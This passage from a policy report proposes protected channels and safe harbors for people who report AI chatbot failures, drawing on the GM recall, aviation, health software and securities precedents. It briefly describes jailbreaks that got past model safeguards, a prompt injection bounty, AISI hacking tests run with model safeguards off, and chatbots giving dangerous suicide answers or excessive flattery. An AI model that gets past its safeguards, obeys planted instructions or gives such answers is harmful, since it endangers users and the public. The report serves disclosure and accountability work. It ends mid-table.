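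**Staff did not understand the technology.** In 2007 a screener proposed investigating the air bags, citing four deaths. A panel declined, partly because its members thought the air bags had failed to inflate in crashes where drivers weren't wearing seat belts and cars had left the road. The panel asked for someone to monitor the problem, but the person responsible left in 2008 and nobody took over.

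In 2012, GM began sending most of its files in a newer Microsoft Word format that NHTSA's software couldn't open. The agency did not notice until after the recall.

A Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints of Cobalt ignitions switching off during driving. His team's February 2007 report said that the key had probably slipped and kept the air bags from deploying. GM sent NHTSA the report that June, but the two NHTSA employees who reviewed it did not record the finding. House committee staff later concluded that NHTSA had enough information by 2007 to identify a possible defect, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US House of Representatives Energy and Commerce Committee review* (2014).

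GM was also at fault. According to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), GM knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable air bags. GM waited about 20 months to tell NHTSA, although the law required it to report the defect within five days. GM admitted failing to disclose the defect, and it forfeited $900 million.

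NHTSA acknowledged that it had not understood the technology or been skeptical enough of what car makers told it, according to Michigan Public's *Safety agency admits flaws, starts reforms after GM case* (2015). The agency has since reorganized its screening so that a specialized division reads each manufacturer's complaints. But in May 2023 the Inspector General published another audit, whose title gives its main conclusion: *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process*.

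An AI company that promised never to punish people for reporting could fail in the same way. More reports might even make the problem worse if the company did not hire more people to read them. Software could help sort them, but someone would still have to act on the results, as Brooks's case showed.

### What an AI user lacks

A Cobalt owner who complained about the ignition switch still had it in her car, where any mechanic could test it. After the crash in Wisconsin, investigators could read the car's data recorder, which showed the ignition in the "accessory" position. A chatbot user can save a conversation but usually can't keep the model that produced it. Once OpenAI or Anthropic withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer check whether it repeats a dangerous answer.

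The trooper found a pattern because NHTSA publishes complaints from strangers. Chatbot companies don't publish the reports they receive, so a user who gets a disturbing answer can't tell whether many others have had the same experience. Publishing chatbot reports would require more care than publishing car complaints, since a conversation can identify someone even without their name.

The US government can already demand records from AI companies, as the Federal Trade Commission did in October 2026. But it has no single agency that can collect public complaints about chatbots, investigate the products and order recalls, as NHTSA can for cars. So when a company ignores a user's report, the user cannot appeal to anyone with the power to order a fix.

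NHTSA already uses these powers on AI that drives cars. In January 2022, after meeting with the agency, Tesla recalled a function that let FSD roll through some intersections without stopping. On December 3, 2025, NHTSA (2025) demanded information from Tesla for an investigation into whether FSD was breaking traffic laws. But the agency's authority is limited to vehicle safety. If a chatbot on the same car's screen told the driver to stop taking epilepsy medication, NHTSA could probably act only if it could tie the advice to a risk on the road.

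Recalling a chatbot would be easier than recalling most cars. The law doesn't require car owners to bring in their vehicles, and some never do, while an AI company can change its model for everyone at once. But that change could destroy the evidence, so a regulator would have to make the company keep a working copy of the old model until the investigation ended.

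## Designs for a protected reporting channel

Many companies already publish rules for testing their websites for security holes and promise not to sue anyone who follows them. In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed extending this protection to AI. Their proposal would cover testing for any output that a usage policy forbids, such as hate speech or instructions for self-harm, and would protect researchers from losing their accounts as well as from lawsuits.

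### The two safe harbors

Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue, or threaten to sue, anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law on unauthorized access to computers. It would also give up claims under the part of copyright law that forbids bypassing digital locks and, for that research only, waive any contract term that bans it. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

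Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for such research. It could not restrict a project on the grounds that the results might hurt the company's interests. It would run an access program with independent and timely review, offer a transparent appeal to anyone it suspended, and restore accounts it had wrongly penalized. The company would promise reasonable efforts rather than a guarantee because the software that flags accounts can't distinguish testers from abusers.

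In return, researchers would agree to test only the systems the company had listed, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also avoid disrupting the service or invading anyone's privacy. If they came across another person's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

### Who judges good faith

Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of the legal safe harbor was that the company should not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question. A company has an interest in finding bad faith when a result embarrasses it, and a researcher can't know beforehand what it will decide, so a promise on those terms does little to reassure a cautious person who is considering a report.

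In a lawsuit, a court could instead decide whether researchers are protected, based on what they did rather than who they were. They would have to be able to justify their conduct afterwards, and an abuser who only claimed to be a researcher would fail that test. But a company can't wait for a court before deciding whether to close an account, so the paper offers two other ways to get an outside judgment.

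One design is advance approval, in which the company would let universities, nonprofits or public bodies decide which researchers get access. Meta had already shared social media data with researchers this way, through the University of Michigan. Each organization would have its own *API keys*, codes that identify whose software is sending requests, and would be responsible for any misuse of them. This would cost the company little and stop it from choosing its own critics. But the company could still pick a few friendly partners, so the paper suggests that the National AI Research Resource, a US program that shares computing resources with researchers, help choose them.

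The other design is review after a suspension. Researchers would first register their names, affiliations, timetable and the rules they expected to break. When software flagged an account, the company would look for a registration and could suspend the account if it found none. If there was a registration, the company would check whether the researcher belonged to a recognized institution, whether the violations matched the plan, and whether the researcher had followed the disclosure rules. If it still had concerns, it could suspend the account and contact the researcher's supervisor. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who would apply published criteria within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

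Registering tests in advance through an institution suits a laboratory that plans weeks of tests. It would not help someone who gets a dangerous answer in a crisis, because they have no institution and could not have registered a conversation they didn't know would go wrong. The legal safe harbor covers anyone who behaves well, but the technical one mostly covers people backed by an organization. Even Reid Southen, the artist who co-wrote the paper after Midjourney repeatedly banned him, would probably have needed an approved organization to vouch for him.

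### What companies have adopted

More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) asked Congress to write the protection into the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill on researchers' access to social media data. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that lawmakers and developers create safe harbors. They said the protection should avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody is accountable for harm.

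OpenAI's wider legal safe harbor, which it adopted after reading a draft of the 2024 paper, remains the clearest result. Anthropic has changed less. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, it promises not to take legal action against people who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow its rules. But the policy excludes adversarial testing of its models and problems with the content of their answers, which are the failures that ordinary users see. On the same page, Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks and other safety issues, but it does not extend the promise to those who do.

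Anthropic's public bug bounty makes the same distinction. The version dated May 7, 2026 excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and false statements by Claude, which people can report to a separate email address. Anthropic will "generally presume" good faith in people who follow the rules, but it still keeps "final and sole discretion" over good faith, more than two years after Longpre and colleagues criticized that wording. It promises to acknowledge each security report within three business days, but does not guarantee that anyone will keep their account.

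OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on March 25. It pays people who show, for example, that text planted by an attacker can hijack someone's AI agent and leak their data, if the attack works at least half the time. The program excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm if there is a specific fix. A dangerous answer about suicide might therefore qualify, but a person with one disturbing transcript will rarely know what the fix is. In its announcement, OpenAI does not commit to protecting participants' accounts.

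### HackerOne's framework

HackerOne runs bug bounties and other reporting programs for many companies. On January 20, 2026, it launched a standard safe harbor for AI research that any of its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). It did this partly because of a gap in government policy. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said this did not necessarily cover all AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

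A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to sue or report researchers for good-faith work, including work that bypasses its technical protections. If someone else sues a researcher, the company will, if asked, help show that the work was done in good faith. The company also exempts the research from conflicting terms of service "on a limited basis". HackerOne's older safe harbor for ordinary software is firmer on this point because companies waive the conflicting terms.

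The framework is mainly a promise not to sue, but the exemption also gives accounts some indirect protection. A company that exempted research from a rule would break its promise if it then closed an account because the research broke that rule. It could still close the account on a different ground, such as a risk of harm, and the framework doesn't require it to keep an account open, restore it or hear an appeal.

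HackerOne's guidance on good faith is closer to what Longpre and colleagues wanted. HackerOne tells companies not to decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and not to withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to industry standards. HackerOne names no one to settle the dispute if they still disagree, and the company controls the account in the meantime.

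It is unclear who has adopted the framework. HackerOne's launch announcement named no adopters. It listed Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but customers don't necessarily adopt the safe harbor. The field for the AI safe harbor is blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy. The field for the older safe harbor is also blank, so the record may be incomplete. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered CyberScoop's request for comment.

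Companies may be slow to adopt HackerOne's AI safe harbor, which they have to opt into. The older safe harbor dates from 2022 and is now on by default for new programs, yet pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found it in 171 of 590 programs, or 29%. This is weak evidence because pwnkit makes automated hacking tools and did not publish its data.

Even full adoption of HackerOne's safe harbor would leave out most ordinary users. It protects people who set out in good faith to test an AI system, or to investigate or fix a possible flaw in it. Someone who asks about suicide methods in a crisis isn't testing the system, and decides to report the answer only after the conversation that could get them banned. A safe harbor for users would therefore have to protect anyone who reports a failure, whatever their reason for starting the conversation. Users would also need somewhere to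 send the report without revealing their account, a way to preserve the evidence, and a right to a response.

### The failed copyright exemption

Researchers also asked the US government for protection. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years. In the round that ended in 2024, the requests included one for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI, which would have covered tests for biased, sexually explicit or infringing output.

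The request's supporters recognized that it had a weakness, because terms of service are not a technological measure. The industry group Hacking Policy Council (2024) and a group of academic researchers conceded this in a letter to the office that August. They argued that breaking the terms often leads a company to impose such measures, which then lock the researcher out, but they also assured the office that an exemption would not change anyone's terms of service or stop companies from applying them.

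Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption. She found that the harms "arise from third-party control of online platforms" and not from Section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Librarian of Congress, who had the final say, adopted her recommendations in full (U.S. Copyright Office, *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding*, 2024). An official said the Copyright Office was not judging whether the research was worthwhile, and that Congress or other agencies might want to act, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

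The reasoning may slightly reassure researchers, because a copyright claim against someone who breaks a company's rules looks weaker if the obstacle is those rules and not a digital lock. But winning the exemption would not have prevented any bans. When a ban is based on a contract, only a promise by the company or a law that overrides the contract can limit it. American regulators have overridden companies' power over reporting in several other industries.

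### Aviation, health software and securities

A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace can report the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend the pilot's license, pays for the system, but the space agency NASA runs it. The FAA started its own program in 1975 and handed the reports over to NASA a year later, because people were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

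NASA date-stamps the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, returns it and keeps no copy. Analysts remove other identifying details before the report enters a public database. The FAA's rules forbid it to use the report itself to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can record the violation but won't impose a fine or suspension, as long as the pilot filed the report within 10 days and can show the stamped strip.

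The FAA does not waive the penalty if the violation was deliberate, involved a crime or an accident, or showed incompetence, or if it has found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

The waiver would matter more to chatbot users than the rule against using the report, because an AI company can often discover the breach without the report.

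Some companies that sold electronic medical record software had contracts that kept hospitals and doctors from sharing what they knew about faults, including screenshots of confusing screens. Congress addressed this in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Under a 2020 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services, developers of certified health software could not restrict communication about its usability, security or users' experience with it. They could protect some trade secrets and other intellectual property, but they could not use those exceptions to stop people from reporting hazards to government agencies.

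The 2020 rule also required developers to tell their customers that they would not enforce clauses in existing contracts that broke the rule. A similar notice would help AI users, who may not know that a threatening clause is void. The department could enforce the rule by withdrawing certification, which hospitals and doctors look for because some Medicare payments depend on it. General chatbots need no such certification, so a similar rule for AI would have to rely on fines or lawsuits.

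A securities rule comes closest to covering ordinary customers. Rule 21F-17, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from contacting its staff about a possible violation of securities law. It covers any individual, not only employees. In January 2024 the brokerage J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over confidentiality agreements with its clients. Between 2020 and 2023 it had asked at least 362 clients to sign them when it gave them credits or settlements of more than $1,000. The agreements allowed clients to answer the SEC's questions but not to contact the agency themselves.

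The SEC can enforce the rule without proving that anyone stayed silent. In its first case under the rule, against the engineering company KBR in 2015, the agency said it knew of no employee whom KBR's confidentiality statement had stopped from contacting it. The same standard would suit AI, because nobody can count the reports that users withhold out of fear. The rule's phrase "any action" might also cover closing a customer's account to keep them from contacting a regulator. But the rule applies only to possible securities violations, and dangerous chatbot answers usually don't involve securities law.

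### One report, step by step

A single design could combine parts of all of these. In the earlier example, a user asks ChatGPT about suicide methods during a crisis and gets a dangerous answer. A week later she is safe and wants the problem fixed, but she fears that OpenAI will close her account if it reads the conversation.

The costs below are illustrative. They are for a channel that receives 100,000 reports a year, about as many as NASA receives, with staff who each cost $150,000 and work 1,600 hours a year.

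| Step | Who runs it | Yearly cost | Law it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | An independent nonprofit or public agency | $2.3 million, at 15 minutes a report | None to begin; a statute to protect names from subpoenas |
| Receipt | The intake body | Very little once the software exists | None |
| Freeze on deletion | The AI company | Little for storage; more for engineering | A duty to preserve, consistent with privacy law |
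| Removal of identity | The intake body | $0.9 million, at 30 minutes for each of 20,000 serious reports | None if the company permits testing |
| Bar on penalties | The AI company, under a regulator or court | Mostly record-keeping | An enforceable promise or a statute that covers customers |
| Reply | The AI company | $1.9 million, at four hours for each of 5,000 distinct failures | A statute, unless companies agree to a deadline |
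| Outside appeal | An independent panel, which companies pay for | $0.3 million, at three hours for each of 1,000 cases | A contract or statute that makes rulings binding |

The total is about $5.4 million a year, or $54 a report, excluding engineering and legal costs, which could be large. A service with hundreds of millions of users might also attract many more reports.

**Intake.** A user uploads a saved copy of the conversation to a website that the AI company does not control. She doesn't have to log in to ChatGPT or explain which law the answer broke. A reviewer checks whether anyone is in immediate danger and how serious the failure is. An intake body that depended on donations from AI companies might hesitate to criticize them, so a fee set by law would be a safer source of funding. The body would hold very private material that the police or opposing lawyers might demand. Congress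 protected similar reports about medical errors in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Without such a law, the best defense is NASA's practice of not keeping names.

**Receipt.** The website gives her a number, the time of the report and a digital fingerprint of the file she sent. The fingerprint would no longer match if anyone changed the file. She can use the number to look up the reply without giving her name. If OpenAI later closes her account, she can use the receipt, like the pilot's stamped strip, to prove that she reported the failure before the closure.

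A freeze on deletion would preserve evidence that OpenAI may have and the user doesn't, such as the exact model version and the scores from OpenAI's safety software. But if the intake body asks OpenAI to preserve the user's conversation, OpenAI learns who reported it.

One solution is a button that lets people preserve any conversation for two years, for any reason. If many people use it to keep recipes or homework, pressing it reveals little. OpenAI would have to let users preserve conversations even after a ban, since some won't think to press the button before then. Even 100,000 conversations as long as Allan Brooks's would take about 600 gigabytes, which costs less than $20 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices.

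OpenAI could also attach a *digital signature* to every conversation a user exports. Anyone could then check that the file came from OpenAI and that nobody had altered it. This would let the intake body confirm that the user's copy was genuine without asking OpenAI about her.

**Removal of identity.** OpenAI could trace her by her own words even if her name were deleted, so the intake staff would write new prompts that describe a similar situation and see whether they produce the same failure. If the dangerous answer appears once in 50 attempts on average, 200 attempts have about a 98% chance of producing it at least once. The staff could then send OpenAI only their own prompts and results.

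Usage policies usually forbid such testing. The intake body would therefore need both safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues propose, and it could realistically register its work in advance. This would extend a protection designed for researchers to people who could never qualify for it themselves.

Rewriting won't work for every case. A few new prompts couldn't recreate what happened to Brooks, because the harm built up over an exchange of a million words. In such cases, the intake body would have to ask the user to choose between staying anonymous and allowing a full investigation. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, runs a bug bounty that passes identifying information to another company only with the researcher's written permission. It shares other details only after that company has promised not to take legal action. An AI company should also have to promise not to penalize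 the user's account.

A bar on penalties would prevent OpenAI from using a user's report, or anything learned from it, as a reason for a warning, suspension or ban. OpenAI could still act on evidence it had obtained independently. American courts apply a similar rule when the government forces a witness to testify in exchange for immunity. Prosecutors may still bring a case against the witness, but they must show that their evidence came from a source independent of the testimony.

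That isn't enough for this user. If OpenAI's software flagged the conversation on the night of the crisis, the company already has independent evidence. The design therefore also needs something like the FAA's waiver, which would spare her a penalty for an unplanned breach if she reported promptly. The waiver would exclude serious crimes, credible threats against other people and deliberate attacks on the safeguards, and companies would need further limits to keep abusers from using reports as cover. OpenAI could still block similar answers or show her a crisis line, because neither is a penalty.

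A company could adopt this bar voluntarily, and the Federal Trade Commission might hold it to its promise. To bind companies that make no such promise, Congress could adapt the SEC's wording and forbid any action that impedes a customer from reporting an AI failure. Congress should also deal with Section 230, a 1996 law that courts have used to dismiss lawsuits over closed social media accounts. It is unclear whether that law protects a chatbot company's decision to ban someone.

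The intake body groups reports of the same failure and sends them to the company together. Three business days would be a reasonable limit for acknowledging them, since Anthropic already promises that to people who report security holes. Within 30 days, the company would have to say whether it had reproduced the failure and what it would do. Users can look up the answer with their receipt numbers. If the company misses the deadline, the intake body publishes that fact, which may be the only pressure available until a law provides for fines.

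**Outside appeal.** If OpenAI closes her account within six months, she can take her receipt to an independent panel. She has to reveal who she is to appeal, but by then OpenAI has already acted against her. The company must produce dated evidence that it had a permitted reason for the ban. If it doesn't, the panel orders it to restore the account, with the saved conversations and any prepaid credit. OpenAI must keep them until the case ends.

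The European Union already has independent bodies that hear disputes over bans on online platforms, but the Digital Services Act does not make their decisions binding. AI companies could agree in their contracts to obey a panel's rulings. Otherwise, a company could keep a user banned even after she wins her case.

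## Preventing abuse of a protected channel

An outside panel that can order an AI company to restore accounts may sometimes order it to restore an attacker's account. Companies therefore have good reason to guard their control over bans. A protected channel has to leave them able to stop serious misuse quickly.

### The case for company discretion

Attackers can do a lot of damage before anyone reviews their case. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it. In one break-in, the attackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If Anthropic had to give suspects a day's notice before closing an account,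 it would often act too late.

Preventing abuse is becoming more important because AI models are getting much better at hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that by December 1, two OpenAI models had compromised a much better protected network in every completed run, without human help. AISI had not planted a way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organizations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

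AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Ordinary customers can't use the models with the safeguards off. But the result shows what someone could gain by getting past them, and companies use bans to stop people who keep trying. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level for hacking. At that level, a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

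Explaining a ban can also help an attacker. A Russian espionage group described in Anthropic's report watched for signs that defenders had detected its software, and it adapted each time. If a company told a group like that which messages had led to a ban, the group would know what to change. An explanation might also expose a source. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says the company began investigating a scam ring in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp, and later shared its findings with other companies and the authorities.

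Attackers also lie about who they are, so a user's claim to have been only testing is weak evidence. One user in China, who had Claude draft specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon, posed as a manufacturer in the US defense industry. Another user, in Russia, said that some of the equipment they were buying was for civilian biomedical work, but Anthropic believes the equipment was meant for government and defense customers. Each of the Russian user's requests was mundane, such as asking for a price quote or a search for suppliers. A panel that saw only one of those conversations would probably have restored the account.

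A suspicious group may also own accounts that look innocent. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team in Russia that was developing a swarm of attack drones, and the team had used eight of the accounts only for ordinary freelance work. The owner of any of those eight could have written a convincing appeal. This may explain why OpenAI sometimes closes an account because of its link to another, although it doesn't show that the links OpenAI finds are always real.

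These arguments strongly support letting a company suspend an account at once, but they give weaker support for letting it close the account permanently without ever justifying the decision to anyone. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical misuse. Threat reports also describe the attackers a company caught and leave out the legitimate users it banned by mistake.

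Bans can also fail to keep determined attackers out for long. In May 2026 Anthropic banned every account it could link to a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days. The platform also began using a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse.

Other attackers can switch to *open-weight* models, which people download and run on their own computers without an account. AISI found that two recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

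Even a delay of a few days or months can give the people who run a vulnerable system time to repair it. But a permanent ban can harm an honest user more than a professional attacker, because the attacker expects to lose accounts and prepares new ones, while the honest user usually has only one.

A protected channel could temporarily give companies the speed and secrecy they need. The company would suspend the account immediately and tell the user only the general reason. It would then have, say, 14 days to show the outside panel its full evidence in confidence, including evidence from linked accounts. The user would stay suspended until the panel decided, but if the company missed its deadline, the account would reopen. An innocent user might still lose two weeks of access, which is a real harm, though a much smaller one than losing the account for good.

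### Malicious users who claim protection

Someone who wanted to misuse a chatbot could ask for something forbidden, submit the answer to the reporting channel, and then argue that the company couldn't punish them because they had reported it.

The best defense is to protect only the report, not everything the reporter has done. Suppose someone makes 50 attempts to get instructions for a weapon and reports one of them. The company couldn't use the report against them, but it could still ban them for the other 49 if its own monitoring had found those attempts.

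One of the extortionists in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, the flaws they reported may well have been real. A rule that protected the reporter might then have shielded a criminal. If the rule protected only the report, the companies could still have called the police.

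The waiver for unplanned breaches is easier to abuse because it excuses the forbidden request itself. Besides excluding serious misuse and requiring a prompt report, it needs further limits:

- It would cover only the conversation that the user reported.
- The user would have to report it before receiving any notice of a penalty.
- After someone had used it twice in a year, a person would review any further request for it.

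The limit of two would apply only to the waiver. Someone who talks to an AI companion every day might see many failures in a year and should be able to report all of them.

Reviewers would also have to decide whether a breach was unplanned. They could start from the US Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research, which Longpre and colleagues extended to AI safety. It requires researchers to work "in a manner designed to avoid any harm" and to use what they learn primarily to promote security or safety. Reviewers can judge both conditions partly from what the person did afterwards. Someone who reports dangerous information the same evening a chatbot provides it is behaving as an honest reporter would, unlike someone who spends the next week asking for more detail and writes in only after a warning.

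Repetition alone shouldn't count as evidence of bad faith when a user is in distress. A person in a suicidal crisis may ask an AI the same forbidden question ten times in one night because they are desperate. The case for good faith is stronger if they report the answer once they are safe.

Professional attackers would probably not use the channel much, because a report draws attention to their conversation and may lead the company to fix the weakness they are exploiting. The people most likely to abuse the waiver are opportunists who have already broken a rule and fear a ban. The limits above would stop most of them from using it repeatedly, though a few would get away with a breach they had planned. That seems acceptable for minor breaches, and the exclusions are meant to cover more serious ones.

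### Reports with dangerous or illegal material

A report of a dangerous answer often has to include the answer. If a chatbot explained how to make a weapon, everyone who handles the report could learn how to make it.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that the lack of a safe place to send such reports is already a problem. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a technique that defeated its model's safeguards on many subjects. He included redacted screenshots, one showing guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Posting the technique online might have gotten the company's attention, but would also have given the technique to anyone who wanted to misuse it.

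Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take these reports. It would grade each one by published criteria, tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the companies a reasonable period to fix the problem before the researcher published anything. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988.

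The clearinghouse would also check the identity of everyone who submitted a report. This makes sense for a researcher with a working attack method, because it discourages people from passing the method around. It would be a bad rule for someone who got a dangerous answer about suicide and already fears exposure. A channel could have one form for reporting conversations anonymously and another, requiring identification, for submitting attack methods.

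Both forms could use *sealed submission*, in which the user's browser encrypts the file before sending it and only a few specialists have the key. Other staff would see the chatbot's name, the date and a short description. Reviewers would delete the dangerous passages once they no longer needed them.

These precautions matter because the reports would be worth stealing. The extortionist who claimed bug bounties also appeared to collect other people's bounty submissions to learn about specific targets. A database of working attacks on AI models would be even more attractive to thieves.

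Secrecy can also protect a company's reputation. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programs for failures involving biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and both require participants to sign nondisclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws that the company has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such terms protect the companies more than the public. They prefer Anthropic's newer program for hacking-related failures in its Claude Fable 5 model. That program doesn't pay, but anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic.

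A protected channel should follow the newer program. It would keep dangerous details secret for as long as they remained dangerous, but the company couldn't use that secrecy to hide that the failure had happened.

The law sets firmer limits on child sexual abuse images, and no company can waive them. In the United States, knowingly possessing such images is a crime, and wanting to report an AI failure is not a general defense. The law allows a narrow defense for someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. If a user uploaded the images to a nonprofit's reporting site, both the user and the nonprofit could be in legal trouble.

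The channel should therefore refuse these images. Its form would ask for a written description of what happened, and would direct the user to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children or its equivalent in their country. Filtering uploads by comparing them with known images wouldn't be enough, because a newly generated image has no match on file.

The form would also have to explain the limits of confidentiality before the user typed anything. Anthropic says it will contact the authorities when it detects such material, activity that helps produce or spread it, or a child who may be at imminent risk of abuse. A company could promise not to close someone's account for describing, in words, an image that the chatbot had produced without being asked, but it could not promise that the police would not get involved.

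### False and coordinated reports

People already use AI to write false complaints. OpenAI's *Tort Report* (2024) describes a small number of accounts that used its models to draft complaints about videos and posts by independent Vietnamese news outlets. The complaints were short and generic. They claimed that a video broke YouTube's or Facebook's rules but gave no evidence. OpenAI couldn't tell whether anyone had submitted them, and every post it could identify was still online.

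A larger campaign may have had more success. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described efforts to silence dissidents by reporting their social media accounts for invented violations. The user claimed that operators had filed thousands of reports against one dissident, Hui Bo, and that X had restricted his account as a result. In another case, the user suggested that some reports included AI-generated screenshots as evidence. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the reports, but it found Hui's account restricted when it checked in November 2025.

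These campaigns tried to get other people punished. A channel for reporting AI failures would be less useful for that, because its reports are about a product. But someone could still submit another person's conversation to try to get that person banned. The company should therefore not penalize anyone, including the reporter, because of an unverified report.

False reports could also damage a company. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts on X whose owners claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered. OpenAI called the claims "entirely false" and concluded that the accounts probably belonged to a network based in China. The posts got almost no attention, and X suspended the accounts.

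A campaign like this could do harm if a regulator or intake body relied on simple counts. In the invented drug example, 100 fake reports of the event would raise the proportional reporting ratio from 5 to 20.

To prevent abuse, the intake body could count the failures it reproduces instead of the reports it receives. It could also require the company's digital signature on each conversation. This would keep out invented transcripts and fake screenshots, but not real failures that someone provoked on purpose. To identify those, staff would have to check whether ordinary questions produced the same result.

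Too much suspicion would also cause errors. Software that treated every sudden burst of similar complaints as a coordinated attack could have discarded the real ones about ChatGPT's excessive flattery in April 2025. OpenAI's judgment about the accounts on X seems sound, because those accounts were new, had few followers and interacted with accounts OpenAI had already linked to the network. But a company shouldn't be the only judge of whether complaints about its own product are fake.

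Penalties for false reports should be narrow. Someone who honestly misunderstood what a chatbot did has not abused the channel, and neither has someone who is still delusional. The intake body could bar anyone who knowingly submits forged evidence from filing more reports. If the penalty were instead the loss of a chatbot account, users who were unsure of their facts would again have a reason to stay silent.

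### Floods of poor reports

Most bad reports are probably not malicious. The project behind curl, a free program that other software uses to transfer data over the internet, used to pay people for finding security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, began to receive many worthless reports that people had written with AI.

He tried several remedies, according to the Linux news site LWN. He added a form that asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but anyone could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. The project ended its bounty program in January 2026.

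Rejecting everything written with AI would have been a mistake. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to a Swedish news article quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Many people reporting a chatbot failure would also use a chatbot to write the report, especially if they weren't writing in their first language.

curl's experience suggests that a general channel should not pay for reports. Without a reward, someone with nothing to report has little reason to write. Companies could keep separate bounties for skilled testers. The experience also suggests that banning people for poor reports doesn't work well, and for AI users it would bring back the fear that the channel was supposed to remove.

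Anyone who opens a channel must also be ready for the volume of reports. Professional Security reports that the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have advised developers to set up sound processes before inviting reports of ways around their safeguards. Otherwise, staff might mishandle the reports.

If a channel received 10,000 reports a month and a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each, the reviews would take 2,500 hours a month, or the work of about 19 full-time staff. If 2% of the reports were useful, reviewers would spend 12.5 hours for each of the 200 useful reports they found.

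If *t* is the time spent reading each report and *u* is the share of reports that are useful, finding each useful report takes *t*/*u* of reading time. Halving *t* therefore reduces this time as much as doubling *u*.

Grouping duplicate reports can save time. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 reports repeat something in the other 4,000. If software groups them, a reviewer can spend 15 minutes on one report from each group and one minute on each of the others to confirm that it belongs there, which takes 1,100 hours in total. The size of each group also gives a rough idea of how common the problem is, unless one person has filed the same report many times.

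Another way is to screen reports quickly before the full review. Suppose a reviewer spends two minutes on every report and sets aside 80% of the poor ones and, by mistake, 10% of the useful ones. The full review then covers only 2,140 reports.

| Method (illustrative) | Hours a month | Useful reports found | Hours for each useful report |
|---|---|---|---|
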